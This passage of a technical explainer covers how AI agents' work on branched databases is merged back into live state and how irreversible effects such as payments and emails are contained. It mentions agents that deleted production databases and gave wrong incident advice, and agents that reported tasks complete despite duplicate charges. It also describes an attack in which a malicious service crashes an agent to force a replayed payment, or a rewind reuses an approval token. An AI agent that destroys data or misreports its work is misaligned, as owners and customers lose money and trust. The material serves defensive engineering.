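Storing the backup elsewhere doesn't help if the agent's credentials can delete it there. Grigorev now exports a backup every night to files that neither the database nor Terraform controls, but he keeps them in the same Amazon account because a second account would be too much work for one person. He also turned on deletion protection, but notes that a command can turn it off. It would be safer to keep backups in a separate account, where the shop's programs can add them but can't delete or overwrite them.

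Delaying a deletion after it is requested gives the owner time to stop it. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions in its dashboard, but not in the older API that the agent used. It has since added the delay to that API and to backups. The delay still helps only if somebody notices that the data is missing before the 48 hours end. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and nobody looks for it until Monday morning, it is too late to recover it this way.

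Someone also has to test the restore. Grigorev had daily backups but had never tried the whole recovery. Now a program creates a new database from the latest backup every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a query on it. It then stops the database, so he pays only for storage and has a recent copy ready to start. The query he describes counts the rows in one table, which proves that the database starts and the table is readable. For the shop, a better test would also check the time of the newest order and start the application on the restored data. The owner should also write down the restore steps, since an agent's advice during an incident may be as wrong as it was at SaaStr.

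Finally, someone has to notice the mistake early. The deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were hard to miss because the applications stopped working. Without a database they also couldn't record new data, so a restore had few later writes to erase. The emptied addresses don't stop the application, so every hour before someone notices adds 200 orders that a full restore would remove, even though the backups are intact.

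An automatic check can shorten that time. If a program counts orders without an address every ten minutes, it finds the mistake within ten minutes, after at most about 33 new orders. The owner has to choose such checks in advance, so they catch only the kinds of damage someone anticipated.

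## Bringing work back to live state that has changed

A disposable copy reflects live state only as it was when the copy was made. If an agent works on a branch from 9:00 to 11:00 while the shop takes 200 orders an hour, live state gains 400 orders that the branch lacks. Colleagues may also have merged code changes in that time. Replacing live state with the copy would erase these orders and changes, as a full restore does. Someone has to combine the agent's changes with the newer ones, and the method that works for code can give wrong results for data.

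### Three-way merge

A three-way merge, which can undo an agent's edit without losing later ones, is also how git combines two branches. It compares them with their common base, usually the commit where the agent's branch began. Suppose the base has a delivery price of £4:

| Base | Agent's branch | Main branch now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | £5 | £4 | £5 |
| £4 | £4 | £6 | £6 |
| £4 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
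| £4 | £5 | £6 | Conflict |

Without the base, git would have two different prices for the first row and could not determine which branch had changed the price. When there is a conflict, git writes both versions into the file between marker lines, and a person or an agent has to edit the result.

Git compares lines of text, not what the code does. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) distinguishes true conflicts, where the changes are incompatible, from false ones, where they only overlap in the text. For example, two agents may cause a false conflict by each adding an unrelated function at the end of the same file. *MergirafSemi* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which two edits affect the same part of the program but are on different lines, so git combines them without a warning.

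Structured merge tools reduce both errors by comparing classes and functions instead of lines. When code doesn't fit their assumptions, they leave the conflict for someone to resolve.

### A clean merge can break the program

Suppose one agent makes the shop faster by keeping prices in memory:

```js
const cache = new Map();

function getPrice(id) {
  if (!cache.has(id)) cache.set(id, db.prices[id]);
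  return cache.get(id);
}

function setPrice(id, price) {
  db.prices[id] = price;
  cache.delete(id);   // forget the old price
}
```

A second agent, working from the same base, adds a way to start a sale:

```js
function startSale(newPrices) {
  Object.assign(db.prices, newPrices);
}
```

Both changes pass their own tests, and git merges them without a conflict. But if a customer looks at a £10 mug and the owner then starts a sale that sets its price to £8, `getPrice` still returns £10. The first change works only if all code that changes a price also clears the cache, and the second agent had no information about the cache. A test that looks up a price before and after a sale would catch the fault, but neither agent had a reason to write one.

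Xia, Wu and Park (2026) use a similar example in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* and measure such failures. They ran the same tests on each patch alone and on the two combined, and counted only the tests that failed in the combination. They first gave agents 417 pairs of tasks from related pull requests that people had merged into Django, a web framework. Only 1 of 834 runs had such a failure.

They then built tasks in which one patch changed a Django function, for instance by renaming it, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. This time 105 of 108 runs failed. When the agent received a short, accurate description of the change, 89 of the 108 runs recovered.

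Neither result shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. The merged pull requests had been through review, which may have removed any incompatibility, and the constructed tasks made a failure almost certain. The researchers' first grading method also counted failures that the merge hadn't caused, because it ran fewer tests on the separate patches than on the combination. An owner who finds a failing test after a merge should run that test on each branch alone before concluding that the merge caused the failure.

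Better text merging can't solve this. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system that merges agents' edits character by character and never reports a textual conflict. Its agents still produced duplicate declarations and calls with the wrong types. The paper estimates that 5–10% of runs had these problems, but also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the figures are of little use.

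### How often agents' changes conflict

Textual conflicts are easier to count because researchers can repeat the merge. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) did this for 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with the target branch. The median conflict affected two files.

The rate rose with the size of the change, from about 9.9% for pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines to nearly 30% for those with a median of 25. It then levelled off at 32–33% for medium-sized changes. Splitting a 200-line change in two would therefore do little to lower the rate, but a two-line fix is much more likely to merge cleanly.

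The overall rate probably overstates the problem. Ogenrwot and Businge included only unmerged pull requests, about 15% of the agent pull requests in the underlying dataset, and a conflict is one reason not to merge. They also didn't compare agents' pull requests with people's. OpenAI's Codex wrote 69% of the sample and had the highest conflict rate, 31.85%, compared with 15.24% for GitHub's Copilot. The agents worked on different projects and tasks, which may explain this gap.

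A team that runs several agents also needs to know how often the agents' changes conflict. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. They tried merging one such pair from each of 747 repositories. Among the pairs they could test, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of those from the same agent product and 41.7% of those from different products.

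Many of these conflicts involved whole files. In 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents.

The same three researchers later cast doubt on the difference between products. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), they compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078), so using a single product is not a proven way to avoid conflicts.

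The second paper also shows that comparing lists of changed files predicts conflicts poorly. In 47.3% of the conflicting pairs, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. Suppose the refund agent branches on Monday and edits `refunds.js`. The owner changes that file on the main branch on Wednesday, and the loyalty agent branches from main on Thursday. The loyalty branch contains the owner's change, although its agent never touched the file. Merging the two agents' branches compares both with Monday's commit, so `refunds.js` can conflict.

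When the researchers applied both agents' edits to a common starting commit, all 48 pairs they could reconstruct merged cleanly. Some of the measured conflicts may therefore come from old branches that would also have conflicted with the main branch. The researchers couldn't separate these cases with the data they had.

When git reports a conflict, choosing one side is often not enough. In a pilot with 1,469 conflicting passages, Subramanian and colleagues compared simple resolutions with the code the project eventually kept. The later pull request's version matched in 49.6% of passages and the earlier one's in 28.4%. In 23.8%, neither version matched, and neither did keeping both.

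### Ten mugs in stock

With data, even a correct merge of two values can give the wrong answer. Suppose the shop has 10 mugs in stock when the loyalty agent forks the database. On its branch, the agent reserves 2 as gifts, which leaves 8. Meanwhile, customers buy 5 from the live shop, which leaves 5 there. After the commit, the stock should be 3.

Suppose instead that customers had bought 9. Only 1 mug would be left, and the shop should refuse the reservation.

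| How the reservation reaches live state | Live stock is 5 | Live stock is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the branch's value | 8 | 8 |
| Replay the change (subtract 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Replay it only if at least 2 remain | 3 | Refused |
| Merge rows by key | Conflict | Conflict |
| Commit only if the data the agent read is unchanged | Refused | Refused |

Copying the value lets customers order five mugs that the shop can't deliver. Replaying the change gives the right answer as long as it includes the condition. In SQL, one statement can do both:

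```sql
UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 2
WHERE id = 17 AND stock >= 2;
```

If live stock has fallen to 1, the statement changes no rows. The program that commits the work has to check for this and treat it as a refusal.

Replaying requires a record of what the agent meant to do. `SET stock = 8` records the new total but not the subtraction that produced it. A program could calculate the difference from the fork point and apply it to live stock, but this works only for quantities that people add to and subtract from. If the agent raised a price from £10 to £12 while the owner cut it to £9, the same arithmetic would give £11, which neither of them chose.

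Merging rows by key applies the logic of the delivery-price table to a database. The key identifies the same product in the base, the branch and live state. The mug's row has changed in both the branch and live state, so the merge reports a conflict and someone has to decide how to resolve it.

A merge by key can also succeed when the combined result breaks a rule. Suppose the shop has 5 mugs in each of two warehouses and must always keep at least 5 in total for replacements. The agent takes all 5 from the northern warehouse on its branch, while live customers buy all 5 from the southern one. The branch and the live database each still show 5 mugs, which satisfies the rule. But the two changes affect different rows, so the merge finds no conflict and leaves the shop with no mugs.

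### Checking what the agent relied on

To catch such cases, the commit has to check the data the agent based its decision on as well as the rows it changed. In databases, this is called optimistic concurrency control. A program works without locks, and the database checks at commit whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program has to start again with current data.

A strict check refuses many harmless commits. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested different checks on PostgreSQL by changing the data between an agent's read and its write. Some changes, such as a withdrawn approval, made the planned action unsafe, and others were harmless.

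| Check when writing | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unsafe writes in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | None |
| The row has the same version number | 80% | None |
| The conditions for the action still hold | 0% | None |

The researchers chose which changes to make, so the 80% only reflects how many of the harmless ones altered the row. But the test still shows how the checks differ. A version check would refuse the reservation after a single mug had been sold, while `stock >= 2` would refuse it only if fewer than two were left.

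The third check depends on someone listing every condition. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, the check missed all five. In the shop, `stock >= 2` doesn't check the total across warehouses.

As with an undo, the check and the write have to be one operation. When a program did them separately, 45.5% of writes were unsafe because the test changed the data between the check and the write.

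If the check uses a version number, the harness should record it when the agent reads the row. In the same experiments, 43.7% of proposals from the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one the model had received. The check sometimes passed because the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the harness recorded the numbers, there were no unsafe writes in the main test.

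For a whole task, the hard part is finding out what the agent read. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that runs agents' likely next actions in advance. Because a shell command can read files without naming them, the system traces reads while the command runs. If a file the command read has since changed, the system runs the command again. Otherwise it can replay the command's recorded changes on the current state.

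*S-Bus* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which uses each agent's web requests to a shared server to reconstruct what the agent read. It misses reads that don't go through the server. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that these made up 74% of reads in one test of S-Bus on coding tasks.

An agent that only reads can also pass on outdated information. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a case where one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it. A second agent had read the first version and handed the task to a third. The second agent wrote nothing to the shared store, so the system had no commit to check.

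Redoing the work is reasonable for a short task but may never succeed for a long one. If an agent reads the whole orders table and works for two hours, the table will have changed by the time it finishes, and it will change again during the next attempt. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locks where repeating the model's work is worse than making others wait. But in a live shop, a two-hour lock on the mugs would stop customers from buying them. It is better to let the agent work on the branch and check a few well-chosen conditions at the end.

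### What branchable databases can merge

Some databases with branches have a merge command, but their descriptions often leave out what matters most, which is what happens to a row that both sides have changed. The clearest account is in *Git4Data* (2026), which describes version control inside a database. Its merge compares the base, the branch and the current table by primary key, the column that identifies each row. The owner chooses one of three rules for conflicts:

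- `FAIL` stops the merge.
- `SKIP` keeps the current table's row, so the mug stock stays at 5 and the reservation disappears.
- `ACCEPT` takes the branch's row and sets the stock to 8.

None of these choices gives 3. `FAIL` is the only safe one for stock, but a conflict over one popular product could then block the agent's other changes. Because the rule applies to whole rows, correcting a product's description also conflicts with a sale of the same product.

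New rows can conflict as well. If the agent creates a test order on its branch and a customer places an order in the live shop, both may get the number 4901. Git4Data treats this as a conflict, but resolving it with `ACCEPT` would replace the customer's order with the test order.

Tables without a primary key are harder to merge. *Version Control System for Data with MatrixOne* (2026) explains that the system matches rows in these tables by their values in every column. If even one value changes, the system can't match the changed row with its original.

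In the text of their BranchBench paper, Ang and colleagues credit only Dolt with full merge support, but their feature table also lists full merge support for Tiger Data and Xata. The table lists partial support for comparing branches in Xata and none in Tiger Data. It lists neither merging nor branch comparison for Neon.

The paper doesn't explain how merging works on Tiger Data or Xata. Their storage services have no information about rows, so a merge by key would need a separate mechanism. BranchBench doesn't time merges either. An owner should test the stock example on any of these systems before relying on that system's merge.

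Zhang's browser database, Zeta-Lite, has one command that publishes a branch's data and table changes to the main database and another that moves a branch's fork point forward to the latest state. When two ordinary transactions change the same row, the second one fails, but Zhang doesn't say whether a branch merge follows the same rule.

### Keeping the migration and discarding the data

A common alternative is to treat the branch's data as test data and keep only the migration script. Zhang describes PlanetScale's branches as a workflow of this kind, for changing a database's structure and deploying the change. For the loyalty tiers, it would work as follows:

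1. The agent develops the script on its branch and commits it to the project's repository.
2. The owner deletes the branch.
3. When the script is ready to go live, a program forks a fresh branch from the current database and runs the whole script there.
4. If the tests pass, the program runs the same script on the live database.

Rerunning the agent's script on the live database repeats its operations instead of copying its results. Suppose customers reach the gold tier at £500, and Ruth had spent £480 when the agent made its first branch. She has since spent another £30. Copying the `tier` column from that branch would leave her in silver, while rerunning the script calculates her tier from current payments and puts her in gold.

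The fresh branch can also expose faults that did not show up on the old one. The agent may have corrected a few rows by hand and left those corrections out of the script, or a colleague may have added another column called `tier` in the meantime. The fresh branch starts to go out of date as soon as it is created, so the live run should follow soon after the test. The script should also check the assumptions it depends on, for example by stopping if any customer ends up without a tier.

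Some work doesn't fit into a general script. Suppose the agent has corrected 300 badly formatted addresses by reading each one. Running it again would cost more and might give different answers. Instead, the agent can export a list of customer numbers, old addresses and corrected addresses. The program that commits the work then changes an address only if the live row still contains the old one, as in Waghmare and Sufi's row-by-row undo.

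### What each way of coordinating wastes

Teams can also reduce conflicts by controlling who may change what, and when. Every method wastes something:

| Method | What it wastes |
|---|---|
| Freeze the original | The time of everyone who needs to change it |
| Let the first commit win | The work on all other branches |
| Rebase each branch | Repeated tests and repairs |
| Use a merge queue | Waiting time, and tests behind a change that fails |
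| Delay tasks that may overlap | Time on tasks that would not have conflicted |

Wang and Zheng's BranchFS combines the first two methods. This combination suits several attempts at one task, but not agents with different tasks. Freezing a live shop for a two-hour task would also turn away 400 orders.

Rebasing reapplies a branch's commits to the latest version of the main branch. The agent can then repair conflicts and rerun the tests before anyone merges its work. On a busy project, the branch may never catch up. If the tests take 15 minutes and someone merges a change every 10, the main branch will have changed again before the tests finish.

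A merge queue solves this by automatically combining approved changes, one at a time, with the latest main branch and merging each only if the tests pass. With 15-minute test runs, the queue can merge four changes an hour, which is too slow if six arrive every hour.

Many queues therefore test several changes at once, each on the assumption that those ahead of it will pass. If each change has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that five in a row pass is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. When one fails, the queue has to remove it and repeat the tests for every change behind it.

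Delaying the agents' work takes more time. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this with the recorded start times and durations of 19,397 pull requests from 97 repositories. Starting each task only after the previous one had finished added a median of 167% to the total time. A rule that delayed only tasks likely to edit the same files added 65% and removed a median of 91.7% of the overlaps.

Even the selective rule may delay agents for little benefit, because overlapping changes don't always conflict. About a third of the overlapping pairs in the researchers' larger dataset shared only configuration, documentation and similar files. The rule also doesn't prevent conflicts between agents that edit different files.

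By comparison, a trial merge on the same machine took a median of 0.02 seconds. With 20 open branches, trying all 190 pairs would take about four seconds at that rate. That is fast enough to repeat after every commit, so a team can tell the affected agents about a conflict while they are still working.

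## Effects outside the copy that a restore cannot undo

When two branches conflict, the owner still has both versions and can choose between them. But once a customer's mail server has accepted an email, deleting the branch it came from or restoring the machine that sent it does not remove it from the customer's inbox. Restoring can even make things worse, because an agent that has lost its record of an action may repeat it.

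### The output commit problem

Researchers studied this problem decades before AI agents, in systems that recover from crashes by returning programs to saved checkpoints. Suppose the program in a cash machine saves a checkpoint at 12:00, pays out £100 at 12:01 and crashes at 12:02. Restoring the checkpoint returns the program to a state in which it has paid out nothing, but the customer still has the money. The need to make sure, before releasing output, that no later recovery will return the system to a state before that output is called the output commit problem. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the problem from 1985 onwards and applies it to agents that pay twice.

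The usual solution is to save first and act second. The cash machine records the withdrawal on disk, then releases the notes. Similarly, Crab doesn't let an agent act until its last step is saved. A small gap remains, because the program can crash after writing the record but before learning whether the action succeeded. A conventional program can handle this by resending the same request with the same reference number, so that the receiver can ignore a repeat, but a language model may write a different request the second time.

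### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes sort effects into five levels, R0 to R4, by how fully they can be undone. Their three conditions for exact restoration define R1: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The examples below are tools Waghmare and Sufi tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
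|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | `git_diff_staged` displays the changes that will go into the next commit |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | `git_commit` creates a commit, which a soft reset removes without touching the files |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable state | `create_table` adds a table to SQLite; dropping it can leave a small internal table behind |
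| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` empties git's index, and adding a file again may not restore a partial selection of its changes |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can restore or offset the effect | `write_query` overwrites database rows and commits at once |

A tool's class normally reflects the most serious thing it can do, but rules can lower the class for particular arguments. The owner can also lower it by saving the earlier state, which is how Waghmare and Sufi's row-by-row undo could reverse a `write_query` even though the tool itself is R4. The save must succeed before the call, and it helps only with private state. Sending content to outsiders stays R4 even if the sender can later delete the stored message.

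An undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi made a commit during an unfinished merge, then ran a soft reset, which restored the files but not git's record that a merge was in progress. They also closed browser tabs containing half-written text. Reopening the tabs restored text in a plain input box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor.

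They have used these classes to build a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol:

| Class | Tools | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 6% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21% |

By this count, 115 (57%) of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. The count is only as reliable as the ratings, which are drafts made with help from AI. The only human check was a review by Sufi, one of the paper's two authors. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

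A match rate of about half is poor for a five-level scale, particularly when the reviewer helped write the paper. Some of the disagreement comes from an unclear rule. If changing a ticket automatically notifies ten people, the registry rates only the change to the ticket, while a reviewer might count the notifications as a disclosure. The pattern of disagreement suggests the registry may understate how many effects are irreversible. The registry also counts tools, not calls, so it can't show how often agents do something irreversible.

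The protocol's own tool labels, such as "read-only" and "destructive", can't mark an action as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the registry.

### A restore can repeat a payment

In the main example in *ACRFence*, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent submits the transfer with a randomly generated reference number, and the bank pays. The agent then asks a receipt service for confirmation. Bob controls this service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer.

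The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it generates a new reference number and sends the $500 again. The bank detects duplicates by reference number, and this one is new, so Bob ends up with $1,000. Without the restore, the crash would have left an unfinished task and one correct payment. Bob could repeat the trick, and each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether an agent duplicates an irreversible action after a restore, using Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B. They simulated a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service with small programs, and took each checkpoint just before the irreversible action. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one.

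The result is fairly strong for this test bed, since ten out of ten would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 70%. But the checkpoint was in the worst possible place, and the experiment used only one model. The researchers don't say whether the runs without a restore included a crash. If those runs had no crash, the agent had no reason to pay twice, and the comparison is weak evidence of how a crashed agent would behave if it kept its memory.

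The researchers also collected at least 45 reports of problems with tool calls in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and resent emails. Many of these problems have causes other than a restore, such as a tool that runs again after the user approves it. The reports are therefore better evidence that duplicated actions are common than that restores cause most of them.

A restore can also bring back an approval that someone has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, it will accept the token again. The researchers tried this twice, and it worked both times. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse,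 because rewinding the agent doesn't change that list.

### When a call times out

An agent can be unsure whether a payment went through even when nothing has been restored. Suppose it asks the shop's payment provider to charge a card and gets a timeout. The request may never have arrived, the provider may have charged the card but its reply was lost, or the request may still be in progress. The agent gets the same error message in all three cases.

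*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested what agents do after a request times out. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services for tasks such as billing and email, and keeps a hidden record of every action they carry out. The six strongest models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. When it had succeeded but the reply was lost, they duplicated it in only 0.5% of episodes. But when the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, the agents sent the request again, and 56% of episodes ended with a duplicate.

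Better checking can't solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when the original request never arrived, which means it must resend the request within that time. If the original did arrive but takes 15 minutes to process, every lookup during those ten minutes gives the same result as if it hadn't, so the agent resends it and both requests go through. Li proves that this holds for any method that relies only on checking, unless a limit on the processing time is known.

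Few real services publish such a limit, but if the provider guarantees one, the agent can wait until it has passed, allow for any delay before new records appear, and then check. With a fixed processing time of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to the right result in 99% of episodes. When processing took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that waited an hour succeeded in only 84%.

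A lookup can even make duplicates more likely. Agents duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up but only 13% of those they couldn't, because without a lookup they usually asked a person. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking, since Li's simulated operator always knew the answer and replied within 15 minutes.

Automatic retries are worse than either. Many software libraries resend a failed request before the model receives any error. In LIMBO, every action happened exactly once in 72% of episodes without such retries, but in only 50% with them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found duplicates in 53% of trials when a harness resent calls after a lost reply. The trials used two small Llama models, but the retry rule probably matters more than the models. An owner should turn off automatic retries for any call that changes something, unless the service can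 recognize a repeated request.

Agents rarely report these mistakes. In 90% of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The shop owner is more likely to find a double charge by comparing the orders with the payment provider's records.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. This works even if the first request is still in progress, so the sender can safely retry without knowing what happened to the first request.

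Li compared a version of LIMBO in which only a few actions accepted keys with one in which every action that needed a key accepted one. The agents chose for themselves whether to use them. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

| What happened to the request | Few actions accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
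| It succeeded, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch succeeded | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't use keys properly. Li examined retries of requests that were still in progress. The agent reused the original key in 432 of them, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate. Two retries used a new key, and both caused a duplicate.

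This seems to contradict *ACRFence*, where the agent used a new reference number every time. The results probably differ because Li's agents still had the original key in their context, whereas a restore to before the payment erases it. Keys therefore protect well against timeouts, but against restores only if they are stored outside the checkpoint.

The harness can preserve an idempotency key through a restore by creating the key itself and storing it outside the restored state, but its developers have to decide which requests count as the same action. If the harness computes the key from the full text of the request, a restored agent that rewords the payment note gets a new key and pays again. If it uses only the invoice number, a shop can't pay one invoice in two instalments, because the provider treats the second as a repeat. A key for each planned payment avoids both problems, provided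 the plan is also stored outside the restored state.

Keeping keys in the harness also protects against a model that picks the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key, explained the rules for retrying, and mentioned a second, invalid key. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The second label was misleading, and two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Still, the harness can store the right key, so there is little reason to leave the choice to the model.

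A key doesn't prevent duplicates if the service doesn't check it. In UndoBench, the agents attached keys to every action, but only three of the 12 test services supported them. Those three had no duplicates. Across all 12, the share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%. Successful recoveries improved, but with so few tasks, the improvement could be due to chance. Keys can also expire. If a service deletes keys after 24 hours and the owner restores Friday's snapshot on Monday, sending the old key again may repeat the payment.

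### A log of completed actions

For services that don't accept keys, the harness can keep its own log of external actions. When a restored agent requests a payment already in the log, the harness returns the saved result and sends nothing to the bank. According to Li, AgentRewind handles calls to outside services this way. The log has to be outside the recovery boundary, or the restore erases it along with the agent's memory.

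The harness must also recognize the repeated request, which is difficult if the agent has worded it differently. Zheng and colleagues propose a separate language model for this, as part of a system also called ACRFence. It would ignore details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and compare the ones that matter, such as the amount and the recipient:

- If the new request means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the old result.
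- If it differs in substance, for example because the agent now wants to pay someone else, ACRFence blocks it until someone confirms that the agent should take a new path.
- If it reuses a spent approval, ACRFence informs the agent before it makes the call.

The researchers had not implemented or evaluated this remedy when they published. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could fool it. The model could also mistake a legitimate payment for a repeat. For example, if the shop owes Bob $500 for each of two invoices, the second might go unpaid.

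A crash can also make the log unreliable. If the harness writes an entry only after a payment succeeds, a crash between the two leaves the payment unrecorded. If it writes the entry first, a crash can leave an entry for a payment that may or may not have happened, and the agent faces the same uncertainty as after a timeout.

UndoBench shows that a log alone does little to prevent duplicates. One of its recovery methods recorded every call but couldn't look up what had happened at the service. It produced duplicates in 52% of trials, compared with 53% for simple retries. Sah and colleagues deliberately withheld lookups from this method, so the result doesn't measure how well a log works when combined with them. For the shop, the log is most useful when the payment provider also lets the harness search for a payment by its reference number.

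### Holding actions until commit

Another approach is to delay an irreversible action until someone has accepted the agent's work. If the refund agent is working on a database branch and its code needs to email a customer, the code can write the message to a table called `outbox` and leave the sending to a separate program that runs only on the live database. If the owner accepts the work, the message goes into the live table and the program sends it; otherwise, the message is discarded with the branch. Programmers call this a transactional outbox. It is particularly useful when an agent makes fifty attempts at a task, because only the chosen attempt's email goes out.

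Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, extend this idea to other tools. A small adapter for each tool tells their system, Atomix, how to treat the tool's effects:

- Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, at once and cancels them if the task fails.
- It keeps changes that it can store locally, such as edits to a file, in a buffer until commit.
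- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, and tells the agent only that they are in a queue.

When a task ends, Atomix closes the list of everything the agent has read and changed. It releases the held actions only once no earlier task can affect the same data. If an earlier task has changed something the agent read, Atomix cancels the agent's task and discards its held emails.

The researchers tested this on 500 tasks that ended in failure or cancellation, so that none of their emails should have gone out:

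| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate after the failure | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

All methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Like Atomix, two other methods held emails back and made no mistakes, so the benefit comes from holding emails back, not from Atomix in particular. The researchers argue that Atomix needs less code for each new tool. They wrote simplified versions of all the rival methods themselves.

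Holding output solves a different problem from recovery. In a test with simulated customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while restoring a checkpoint and retrying completed 16.

Atomix relies heavily on its adapters, as the misclassified email tool shows. It also can't hold an action that doesn't pass through one, so a coding agent that can run `curl` in a shell could contact a mail service directly. Blocking the sandbox's other outgoing connections would prevent this.

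Some actions can't wait because the agent needs their results to continue. It may need to know whether a card payment succeeded before it reserves the goods, though it rarely needs an answer to an email before moving on. If a task has two held actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no system above the tools can prevent this, because ordinary mail servers and payment services can't commit together. Atomix records which actions went through and leaves the rest to a person.

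### Compensation through sagas

When an action has to happen before the whole task is certain to succeed, the remaining option is to offset it if the task fails. A saga, a method database researchers proposed in 1987, splits a long task into steps and gives each one a compensating action. Suppose the shop reserves a mug, charges the customer's card and then fails to book a courier. The saga refunds the card and then releases the mug, working in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

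A programmer writes the steps of a conventional saga in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the harness has to work out the compensation from what the agent did. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs each tool call. If a call fails, RAC tries it again and then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If both fail, it goes back through the log, runs the compensating action for each completed step, and adds a summary to the agent's context. The owner or the tool's developer can specify which action compensates which, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to choose the action.

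The researchers tested RAC on three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each method had three runs per task, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with permanent failures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights, of which the third always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

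RAC did best overall, but only the flight task required the agent to undo several completed actions. In the two machine tasks, RAC succeeded without running any compensating actions, so those results are evidence that its retries work. When the researchers repeated the flight task with the stronger model GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs, and they suspect hallucinations were the cause. RAC relied on a language model to find the compensating actions in this task. Specifying them in advance might have been more reliable, but the researchers didn't report a run that did so.

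Three runs are too few to rank the methods. The comparison with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensation first, is even weaker because the researchers couldn't get its published code to work and had to rebuild parts of it.

Two of RAC's rules could cause harm in a real shop. It retries calls whose errors look temporary, which can charge a card twice after a timeout. It also assumes that a tool without a compensating action has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. If a task fails after the agent has sent an email, RAC skips the email and continues. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer because it treats an unknown tool as irreversible.

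Even successful compensation doesn't undo every effect. A refunded customer has still been without the money for a few days and may have received two confusing emails. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The compensating action can also time out, and then the agent has to find out whether the refund went through.

### Handing an unresolved action to a person

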